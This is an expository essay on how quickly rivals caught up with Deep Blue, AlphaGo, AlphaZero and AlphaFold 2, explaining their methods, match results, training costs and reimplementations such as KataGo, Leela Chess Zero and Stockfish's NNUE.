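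The chips were the immediate reason for Deep Blue's lead, since they let IBM combine a detailed evaluation with an enormous search. They were decisive only because nobody, including IBM, yet had software that could do without them. Hsu expected rivals to need such chips too. In 1999 he was forming a company to make one for consumers, and he thought it might let a desktop computer beat the world champion as early as 2000. The programs that drew with Kramnik and Kasparov did not use such a chip. Their developers matched Deep Blue's result by a cheaper method, without rebuilding IBM's machine or raising as much money, while ordinary processors became faster each year.

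## AlphaGo and how long rivals took to reach superhuman Go

AlphaGo did not depend on special chips, at least at first, whereas Deep Blue's rivals could read how its chips worked but had no one to fund making them. When DeepMind explained AlphaGo's method in *Nature* in January 2016, the program ran on ordinary processors and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once and which anyone could buy. Two months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Even so, no rival program showed it could reliably beat top professionals until 2018.

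In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has roughly 250 moves to choose from each turn, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Evaluating positions was an even bigger obstacle for Go programs than the number of moves. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on other stones all over the board, and nobody managed to write a good formula for it.

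The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins. They reached the level of strong amateurs but not of professionals (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020, *The Game Is Not over Yet*).

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search but used neural networks to decide which moves deserved attention and who was winning.

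The policy network gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human experts in 28 million positions from an internet Go server. It predicted the expert's move in 57% of positions outside the training set, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by self-play, running games between versions of it for a day and making the winning side's moves more likely. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong free program. The best earlier network trained only on recorded games had won 11%. Yet AlphaGo's search used the original network, perhaps because it suggested a wider range of good moves.

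The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, because positions from the same game are so alike that the network could have memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate new positions.

The tree search combines the two networks in thousands of short passes. Each pass starts at the position on the board and follows one line of play, choosing at every step the move *a* with the highest score:

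score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average result of earlier passes through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P*(*a*) is the probability the policy network gives the move. *N*(*a*) is the number of earlier passes through the move, and *N* is the total for all the moves. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives the rule in this form for a later program, KataGo. AlphaGo used a variant of it. The table shows an invented example after 100 passes, with *c* = 1.

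| Move | Policy network's probability | Passes so far | Average result | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.080 | 0.630 |
| B | 0.30 | 23 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.650 |

The next pass goes through C because the search has barely tried it, even though its results have been the worst. If the pass leaves C's average at 0.40, C's score drops to about 0.60 and the search returns to A. The search tries a move early if the policy network rates it highly, but keeps trying it only if the results are good.

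When a pass reaches a new position, the value network estimates how good it is. AlphaGo also plays the game out from there with a much cruder network, which picks moves 1,500 times faster, and averages the result with the value network's estimate. The combined score is then included in the average for every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most passes, which is A in this example.

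### Learning without human games

Silver and Hassabis announced a simpler and stronger version of AlphaGo in *AlphaGo Zero* (October 2017). AlphaGo Zero uses one network for both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. It learned without any human games and does not play games out to judge positions.

The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, running a search before each move. For every position, the system stores the share of passes that each move received (π) and, once the game is over, the result (*z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss). Training then adjusts the weights (θ) to reduce a loss function, a measure of how wrong the network's move probabilities (*p*) and its estimate of the result (*v*) were:

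loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *k*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a bad estimate of the result. If the network estimated a player's result at 0.5 and that player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25. If the player won, it is 0.25. The second term pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's. In the example above, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while the search gave them 74%, 23% and 3% of its passes. The second term is then about 0.72, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.67 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising.

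The network thus learns to predict the search's results without searching, and the next search starts from better predictions. According to *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), after every 1,000 training steps the new network played 400 games against the current one and replaced it if it won at least 55% of them.

Anthony, Tian and Barber at University College London developed the same loop independently. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls it Expert Iteration and applies it to Hex, another board game, on a 9 × 9 board. Their program started with only the rules and won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when each used 10,000 passes a move. They published a first version of the paper after DeepMind had submitted its own but before DeepMind's came out, so neither group could have copied the other's publication. But both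 groups built on the original AlphaGo, so this shows only that people who had read about AlphaGo could take the next step. Anthony and his colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero's training used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as theirs.

### What DeepMind showed, and when

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result secret until the *Nature* paper of January 2016. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March. Around New Year 2017, a stronger version beat leading professionals online under the name Master. In May 2017 AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and DeepMind retired it from competition.

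AlphaGo Zero came five months later. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. After 40 days, it won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. In December, DeepMind presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess and shogi as well as Go, and beat the AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

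DeepMind never released the program itself. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen judged, however, that the papers contained enough information to rebuild it.

### When rivals caught up

AlphaGo's lead was short if matching it only meant sometimes beating strong professionals. Zen, a Japanese program, won one of three games against the veteran champion Cho Chikun in November 2016, ten months after the *Nature* paper. Fine Art, from the Chinese company Tencent, beat the young Japanese professional Ryo Ichiriki in March 2017.

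Beating the best players almost every time took longer. In January 2018 Fine Art beat Ke Jie despite giving him a two-stone head start. American Go E-Journal's *Golaxy, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art carry on AlphaGo's pioneering work* (2018) reported that he also lost that spring to Golaxy, another Chinese program. Each was a single game, which is weak evidence of how often either program would have won.

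Facebook's ELF OpenGo had the more convincing record. In May, Tian and Zitnick (2018) reported in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that it had won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players. The later ELF OpenGo paper gives the final score as 20–0. The program ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds a move, while the humans had unlimited time and earned extra money if they won. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, calculated that a 20–0 score is compatible with a true winning rate as low as 83%.

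The length of this lead depends on when AlphaGo became reliably superhuman. It lost a game to Lee Sedol, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017.

| Level of play | First shown by AlphaGo | Matched by | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats strong professionals sometimes | January 2016 | Zen, November 2016 | 10 months |
| Beats top professionals reliably, counting from Lee Sedol | March 2016 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 26 months |
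| Beats top professionals reliably, counting from Ke Jie | May 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 12 months |
| Equals AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | October 2017 | Retrained ELF OpenGo, February 2019 | About 16 months, but uncertain |

The last row is uncertain because no outside program ever played AlphaGo Zero. Facebook trained a new version of ELF OpenGo from scratch, which Tian and colleagues called "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller networks, the size used for the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. But DeepMind also trained a network twice as deep for 40 days. Its rating was almost 700 Elo points higher, which would mean winning about 98% of games against the three-day version. The real gap may have been smaller, since Tian and colleagues found that ratings based on a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to be inflated.

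Chains of indirect comparisons are no more dependable. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the human rating of a private copy of AlphaZero running a short search. They got about 3170, 3420 or 3810, depending on which weaker program they used as the link and how strong they took it to be. The best human was rated 3845 at the time. The lowest estimate is only about high enough for the world's top 300, while the highest is close to the champion's rating. Wang and colleagues nevertheless thought that the latest versions of KataGo were probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, because they had benefited from years of better methods and much more training. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish when a rival first equalled the 40-day version.

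### The cost of training

By 2017 playing at this level no longer took much hardware. The version that beat Lee Sedol used 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, but Master and AlphaGo Zero needed only four. These four TPUs were almost certainly used for playing, since DeepMind's figure for the earliest version, 176 GPUs, also refers to playing. Scientific American, however, took the four TPUs to be the hardware that trained AlphaGo Zero. Tian and colleagues noted that the AlphaGo Zero paper left out how many machines had produced the self-play games, which they guessed took the largest share of the computing.

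The known figures for programs that used the same approach vary enormously.

| Program | Chips used for self-play | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo, retrained | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' GPUs | More than a year | Unknown |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

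To get round the cost, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017. Volunteers played the training games on their own GPUs, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. In late April 2018 it was the strongest program that the public could download, yet it lost 198 of 200 games to Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Facebook first announced a 200–0 result, then replayed the games after finding that it had given Leela Zero too little time. Leela Zero later became much stronger than ELF OpenGo, partly by training on games that Facebook's networks had played.

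KataGo was mainly the work of David Wu at the trading firm Jane Street. It overtook the retrained ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the training computation, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs used the same amount of search. Wu also estimated that KataGo learned about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, although the records of Leela Zero's training were incomplete.

One of Wu's changes was to have KataGo run a long search on only a quarter of its turns and a short one on the rest, so that it could play more games with the same computing power. The network needs long searches to learn which moves are good, but it also needs many games to learn to judge positions, because each game yields only one result. Another change was to make the network predict who would own each point of the board at the end. Errors in these predictions show which parts of the board the network misjudged,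 which the result of the game alone does not.

Wu removed each of six groups of changes in turn and found that training then took 1.25 to 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Multiplied together, these factors come to about nine, well short of 50. Wu suspected that the tests underestimated the gains because they lasted only about two days each, and he attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering. Most of the six groups would have helped in other games too, but two relied on knowledge of Go that DeepMind had deliberately left out.

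### A two-year lead or an expensive copy

AlphaGo can look like strong evidence that a leader can keep a long lead even after publishing its method. Rivals had the *Nature* paper from January 2016, and they understood it. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017), by another team of Go programmers, describes how DeepMind trained the networks that predict moves and evaluate positions, down to the number of input features. Facebook's own program, Darkforest, also used a network to predict moves. Yet no rival showed that it could reliably beat top players until 2018.

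Computing costs don't explain the first part of this delay very well. Training the original value network took 50 GPUs for a week, about one GPU-year, which large technology companies could easily afford. AlphaGo's design was harder to copy, with several separately trained networks and 48 input features that its designers had chosen for each point of the board. According to *Learning to Play*, fitting the slow networks into a fast search also took a good deal of software engineering. But it is unclear how hard the largest companies tried in those two years. Facebook began the project that became ELF OpenGo only in early 2018.

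Rivals copied DeepMind's work much faster once it had published AlphaGo Zero. Facebook's program beat professionals about four months after the project started, and Facebook finished within seven months of the paper. Facebook did not have DeepMind's code, and Tian and colleagues had to choose several settings that the papers left out, including the constant *c* in the search formula, but the missing code did not delay them for long. By early 2019, Tian and colleagues could list four other open reimplementations of the method, including Tencent's PhoenixGo, and several private ones.

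During these months, computing costs did hold back groups without thousands of chips. Leela Zero's developers had read the same paper and started earlier than Facebook, but in April 2018 their program was far weaker than Facebook's. Bugs slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training, which may explain part of the gap. Still, Facebook AI Research (2019) expected that most researchers could not repeat its results even with its code, because they lacked the computing power.

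Wu's 27 GPUs were enough to train KataGo only because he used techniques that he worked out after 2017, partly by drawing on other people's experiments with AlphaGo Zero's method. A group without those techniques needed more hardware, so KataGo's low cost doesn't show that small groups could have matched AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

The two-year figure combines a slow period and a fast one. For nearly two years after the *Nature* paper, rivals had a complicated method and made only partial progress. DeepMind then published a simpler and stronger method, AlphaGo Zero, and a company with enough chips needed only months to use it. If DeepMind had not published it, its lead might have lasted longer, though perhaps not much longer, since Anthony and his colleagues had already found the same loop.

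### What "superhuman" leaves out

All these dates are based on games against opponents who were trying to play good Go. Wang and colleagues instead trained a program only to beat KataGo, with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The program lost to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a strength well above any human's. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before.

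One member of the team, a strong player, learned the tactic from the attacking program's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art with the same tactic. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but the attacking program, after further training of its own, won 47% of its games against the improved version.

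"Superhuman" is therefore accurate for ordinary play but does not mean that no human can win. Programs built on the same method as AlphaGo Zero share this weakness, so it may well have had it too, though nobody outside DeepMind could check. Its rivals' losses to this tactic therefore don't show that they had failed to catch up.

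## AlphaZero and the response of existing chess programs

Unlike Go programs before AlphaGo, chess programs had long been stronger than any human when DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. The best chess programs also played each other in public tournaments year-round. AlphaZero beat the leading program with a method developed for Go. Its lead in chess is therefore a test of whether capable rivals and an active community make catching up faster.

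### One method for three games

AlphaZero learns by the same loop of self-play and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, without the parts that suited only Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training positions out of each one. AlphaZero doesn't do this, because chess pawns move only forwards. Chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) also allow draws, so AlphaZero's network predicts the average result instead of the chance of winning. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the full paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (December 2018), reports that AlphaZero used one network design and nearly the same settings for all three games.

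Chess looked like a poor fit for AlphaZero's method. The network applies the same weights at every point of the board, which suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere and concern neighbouring points. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its row, and a queen can cross the board in one move. The strongest chess programs had also relied on alpha-beta search for at least 40 years, and programs that combined it with a neural network had been unable to compete with faster ones that used handwritten formulas. The 2017 preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* suggests that this was because alpha-beta search tends to carry the largest error in a network's evaluations back to the choice of move. AlphaZero's tree search averages the evaluations of many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out.

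DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The developers also had to program the rules of each game and decide how to present it to the network. They described a Go position with 17 grids of numbers, a chess position with 119 and a shogi position with 362.

### The matches against Stockfish

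The free program Stockfish had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament that serves as an unofficial world championship for chess programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero played two main matches against the 2016 version of Stockfish.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |
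| Equivalent rating advantage | 100 points | 52 points |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 processor threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions already searched | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions of the first match in a comment that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. He said Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it spend extra time on critical moves, which is useless when every move gets exactly one minute. He also said the version was a year old, ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for that many threads. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained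 that AlphaZero had used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop.

Nakamura was mostly wrong. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to produce the training games, but AlphaZero played the match on four, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads, more than most laptops can run. Romstad's objections were stronger, and the second match addressed most of them. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, adds that Stockfish could also consult tables of perfect endgame play. As Romstad had predicted, the share of draws rose, from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's rating advantage fell by about half. DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero, which may account for some of the change.

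DeepMind then tested AlphaZero against a development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, with almost the same result. It also gave Stockfish a strong book of prepared opening moves, which helped Stockfish win a good number of games with White, but not the match. Even so, the newest version DeepMind tested was almost 11 months old when the paper came out, and DeepMind ran all the matches itself.

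The hardware AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on is hard to compare, because Stockfish could not use TPUs. Silver and colleagues judged one of their TPUs roughly equal to a Titan V, a GPU that anyone could buy. The matches with unequal thinking time are more informative, because AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. An unfair hardware advantage would have to be worth more than a factor of ten in thinking time to explain these results.

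In shogi, AlphaZero beat Elmo, the 2017 world computer champion, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and scored 91.2% in a later match. Elmo was a weaker opponent than Stockfish, since it had failed to make the top five in another major tournament that November. AlphaZero later played a second strong shogi program and again won by a wide margin.

### Rebuilding AlphaZero with volunteers

Romstad thought that hobbyists could not afford to train a program like AlphaZero, but that a large network of volunteers' computers might. About a month later Gary Linscott, another Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero, an adaptation of the volunteer Go project Leela Zero. As in Leela Zero, volunteers supply the training games and a central server trains the network on them. DeepMind had generated 44 million chess games in nine hours. Leela's volunteers were producing about a million games a day in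 2025, and even at that rate 44 million games would have taken them about six weeks.

In April 2018 Leela entered the lowest division of the TCEC and lost 25 of its 28 games. Its only win came when the opposing program crashed. By that autumn it could compete with the best programs, and in February 2019 it lost the TCEC's 100-game final to Stockfish 49.5–50.5. That same month it won its first important tournament, the TCEC's knockout cup, beating the program Houdini in the final. In April it won the Computer Chess Championship run by the website Chess.com, and in May it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 to win the TCEC itself.

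In the May match, Leela won 14 games against Stockfish, lost 7 and drew 79. An equally strong program would have won at least 14 of the 21 decisive games about 9% of the time, so this match alone is only moderate evidence that Leela was better. Leela won the title from Stockfish again in April 2020, 52.5–47.5, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Leela's developers did not have a complete description of AlphaZero until December 2018, when the full paper supplied pseudocode (a simplified outline of the program) and details that the preprint had left out. In Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), the team began listing what it had done differently. For example, DeepMind had randomized the choice of moves only in the first 15 moves of each training game. The developers soon made changes to match AlphaZero, and Leela became stronger and learned more efficiently.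 But Leela had already come close without the missing details, taking third place in a Chess.com championship that began before the paper appeared.

### Stockfish and a small network from shogi

Stockfish caught up by a different method, which began with a neural network design that runs fast on an ordinary processor. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018), a document for a shogi programming championship, described the design in April 2018. It became known as NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network.

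Most strong shogi programs at the time evaluated a position by adding up weights for the relative arrangement of three pieces. This was fast because after a move the program only had to subtract the weights that no longer applied and add the new ones. But a sum cannot account for an arrangement being valuable in one situation and useless in another. Neural networks can capture such differences, but networks like AlphaZero's were too slow without a GPU or special chips. Nasu designed a network that kept the fast sum as its first layer and put three much smaller layers after it.

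Each input to the network is either on or off, and stands for one combination of the player's king on a certain square and another piece in a certain place. The shogi network had 125,388 such inputs, each with its own column of 256 weights. The first layer adds up the columns of all the inputs that are on. When a move turns position *p* into position *q*, the program gets the new sums *v* from the old ones:

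*v*(*q*) = *v*(*p*) − (columns of inputs that the move turns off) + (columns of inputs that it turns on)

The table gives an invented chess example with only three sums, for a knight that moves from g1 to f3.

| | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Subtract the column for the knight on g1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Add the column for the knight on f3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
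| After the move | 0.60 | −0.25 | 1.05 |

The network then raises any negative sum to 0 and lowers any sum above 1 to 1, so the next layer receives 0.60, 0 and 1. Because of this step, the same piece can count for more in one position than in another.

A shogi position has 38 pieces besides the two kings. Calculating the sums from scratch means adding 38 columns, whereas a move without a capture changes only two. The program keeps one set of sums for each player's king and has to recalculate that player's set in full when the king moves. It also recalculates the later layers for every position, but they contain only about 17,000 of the network's 32 million weights.

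In early 2020 the Japanese programmer Hisayori Noda put an NNUE network into Stockfish. The program searched about half as many positions per second but played better. Stockfish's developers adopted the network that August and kept their alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 rating points over 60,000 fast test games. The network had learned from evaluations of millions of positions, which moderately deep searches had produced, whereas AlphaZero had needed long training that started from random play. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, later that month the developers made the program a hybrid that used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material and otherwise kept the old formula.

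Stockfish 12, the first official version with the network, came out in September (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). In October Stockfish beat Leela 54.5–45.5 in the TCEC final, and it has kept the title since. The combination of alpha-beta search and a neural network, which could not compete in 2017, was the best in the world three years later. The averaging that DeepMind credited for AlphaZero's success was therefore not essential if the network was fast enough.

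### Whether strong rivals shortened the lead

Chess programs could already beat every human before AlphaZero, so its advantage was only over other programs. The clearest test of whether a rival had caught up is whether it could also beat the then-current version of Stockfish in a long match. Leela Chess Zero first did so in May 2019, 17 months after the AlphaZero preprint.

Nobody knows exactly when a rival became as strong as AlphaZero, because DeepMind never released the program. Leela's score in May 2019 implies a 24-point advantage over Stockfish, compared with AlphaZero's 52, but Leela faced a newer version. Leela and AlphaZero were equally strong if Stockfish had gained about 30 points between the two matches, which is plausible after more than two years of development. Stockfish had almost certainly overtaken AlphaZero by September 2020, when Stockfish 12 was about 130 points stronger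 than a version that was already newer than the one AlphaZero had beaten. Differences tend to be larger in fast games than in slow ones, but probably not by enough to reverse the order.

In Go, Facebook built a program that reliably beat top professionals only seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Leela faced a harder test in chess, because it had to beat the best existing program, which was itself improving, while Facebook's program had to beat people. Facebook also had 2,000 GPUs, and no company is known to have put comparable resources into rebuilding AlphaZero for chess. The longer delay in chess is therefore better evidence about the effect of computing power than about the value of an active community.

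The chess community helped AlphaZero's rivals in some ways. Its programs were already so good that they had only 50 to 100 rating points to make up. Leela's experienced founder came from the community, as did Stockfish's system for testing a change over tens of thousands of games. The programs also played in public tournaments, so their progress can be dated more reliably than that of Go programs.

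However, chess programmers were slow to use NNUE after it became public. Nasu described it less than five months after AlphaZero's announcement, but Stockfish didn't adopt it until more than two years later. The paper had only its abstract in English, which may have contributed to the delay. Once Noda had a working version for chess, adoption took only months. If someone had started on one in mid-2018, an established program might have caught up with AlphaZero as early as Leela did.

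DeepMind was at least as interested in having one method for several games as in playing strength. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) presented this generality as a step towards systems that can solve a wide range of real-world problems. Other developers imitated it less than they did the playing strength. Volunteers covered the same three games with separate projects, Leela Zero for Go, Leela Chess Zero for chess and AobaZero for shogi. They probably could have combined them, since Linscott had adapted a Go program to chess so soon after the preprint, but chess players had little use for a program that also played shogi.

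## AlphaFold 2 and the difficulty of building a whole system

DeepMind described AlphaZero's method on the day it announced the results, so chess programmers could start copying it straight away. It was more secretive about AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes. DeepMind announced the result on 30 November 2020 but did not publish the method until 15 July 2021. For those seven and a half months, rivals knew a solution existed but had only a short talk, an abstract and a simple diagram to work from.

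A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is quick and cheap to read, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins were known, against billions of known sequences. Researchers had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence for more than 50 years.

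### A blind test every two years

Since 1994 the field has measured progress in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not made public, so nobody can look up the answers or train on them. They send out the sequences, research groups return their predictions within three weeks, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental structures. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that 97 groups from 19 countries entered the 2020 round, CASP14.

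The main score is GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and measure how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its true position. If *P*₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre), *P*₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

A prediction with 50% of the atoms within 1 Å, 75% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores about 79. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that random predictions score around 20, that a prediction scoring 50 has the rough arrangement right, and that a prediction must also get the small details right to score above 90. The organisers treat scores above 90 as competitive with experiments, which also have errors.

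AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. The first AlphaFold had won the previous round, in 2018, with the best prediction for only a third of the targets. The organisers, who count 96 targets, found that other groups outscored AlphaFold 2 on just four. AlphaFold 2's median error along the main chain was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best group's was 2.8 Å. AlQuraishi had not expected such accuracy until the late 2020s.

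The other groups' best predictions in 2020 were also clearly better than the best of 2018, and even automatic servers had caught up with the first AlphaFold. DeepMind had made this easier with two talks at the 2018 conference, which, according to AlQuraishi, gave enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away.

### From related sequences to atoms

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms. It lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The alignment contains clues to the protein's shape, as Carlos Outeiral, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explains in *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021). For example, the attraction between a positively charged amino acid and a negatively charged one next to it may hold the protein together. If a mutation reverses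 one charge, the protein may not fold properly unless another mutation reverses the other. So if two columns tend to change together, their amino acids are probably close to each other in the folded protein. This idea was decades old, and most groups at CASP14 used it.

The next part, the Evoformer, was new. It works on both the alignment and a second table, which describes the relative position of every pair of amino acids. Each of its 48 blocks updates both tables using attention, a technique in which a network learns how much each item should influence the others. If columns 10 and 50 of the alignment change together, a block records in the second table that those positions are probably close. This makes it more likely that positions 12 and 48 are also close, and the next block can give more weight to evidence for that in the alignment.

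The entries in the pair table also have to fit together in three dimensions. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A can be at most 11 Å from C. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B. This update doesn't enforce the distance limit, but it makes the limit easier for the network to learn.

The structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It represents each amino acid as a rigid triangle that can move and rotate freely. All the triangles start at the same point, and the module moves them into place over eight rounds. It can break the chain during these rounds, which lets it correct one part of the protein without moving the rest.

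In training, the main measure of error compares the prediction with the true structure from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn:

error = average over all *k* and *i* of min(*d*(*k*, *i*), *c*)

Here *d*(*k*, *i*) is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom *i*, as seen from amino acid *k*, and *c* is a cap. Suppose the network gets both halves of a protein right but the angle between them wrong. Seen from an amino acid in one half, the atoms in that half are in the right place and only those in the other half are misplaced. If the halves are the same size, about half of the distances are zero and the cap limits the others, so the network gets credit for the parts it has right.

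AlphaFold 2 then feeds its prediction back into the network and runs the network again, up to three more times, a process DeepMind calls recycling. With all three repeats, a prediction passes through 192 Evoformer blocks. Jumper and colleagues extracted a structure after each block. For one protein, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks, but for a difficult coronavirus protein it kept rearranging the parts almost to the end.

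DeepMind also trained the system on its own predictions (self-distillation). It trained a first network mainly on experimental structures, used it to predict structures for about 356,000 other sequences, and kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, taking three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and the rest from experiments. The predictions contained no new measurements, but the second network had a harder task because it was given only pieces of the proteins and parts of the alignments. Self-distillation made the final system considerably more accurate.

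### One idea or many

Jumper and colleagues ran ablations on AlphaFold 2, removing a component and retraining the network, and concluded that many different mechanisms contributed. If one idea had produced most of the gain, removing it should have ruined the system. *Starting at Go* (2023), an article on AlphaFold in the journal *PNAS*, describes the mechanisms' contributions as largely adding up to the whole.

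Some components can compensate for each other's absence, though, so removing two together can lower accuracy by more than the sum of removing each alone. In a related test of the sequence databases, leaving out one large database lowered the average GDT score by 0.4 points and leaving out another lowered it by 0.7, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi describes a similar pattern in the network. Removing either recycling or the structure module's special attention mechanism, which compares positions in three dimensions, hardly affected accuracy, but removing both lowered it considerably.

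Ablations remove parts from a finished system, so they show what its designers could have left out. A rival adding one of the ideas to an older program might have gained much more from it than the finished system did, or nothing.

DeepMind had no special data to explain its success. The experimental structures were public, and DeepMind released its largest sequence database, which several other CASP14 teams used. Later evidence also points to the network's design. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained versions of it on less data. One version, trained on 1,000 protein chains (less than 1% of the full set), scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The first AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 at CASP in 2018. The test proteins were different, so the two scores are only roughly comparable, but the hundredfold difference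 in training data is large enough for a rough comparison to be informative.

Other groups were working on several of the ideas in AlphaFold 2, but only DeepMind had combined them all in a working system. A team at Facebook developed a similar way of applying attention to alignments at about the same time. AlQuraishi and John Ingraham had each led work on networks that predicted structure directly from sequence, although neither network was competitive. AlQuraishi's group had also spent two years working on refining structures in three dimensions when DeepMind did it first.

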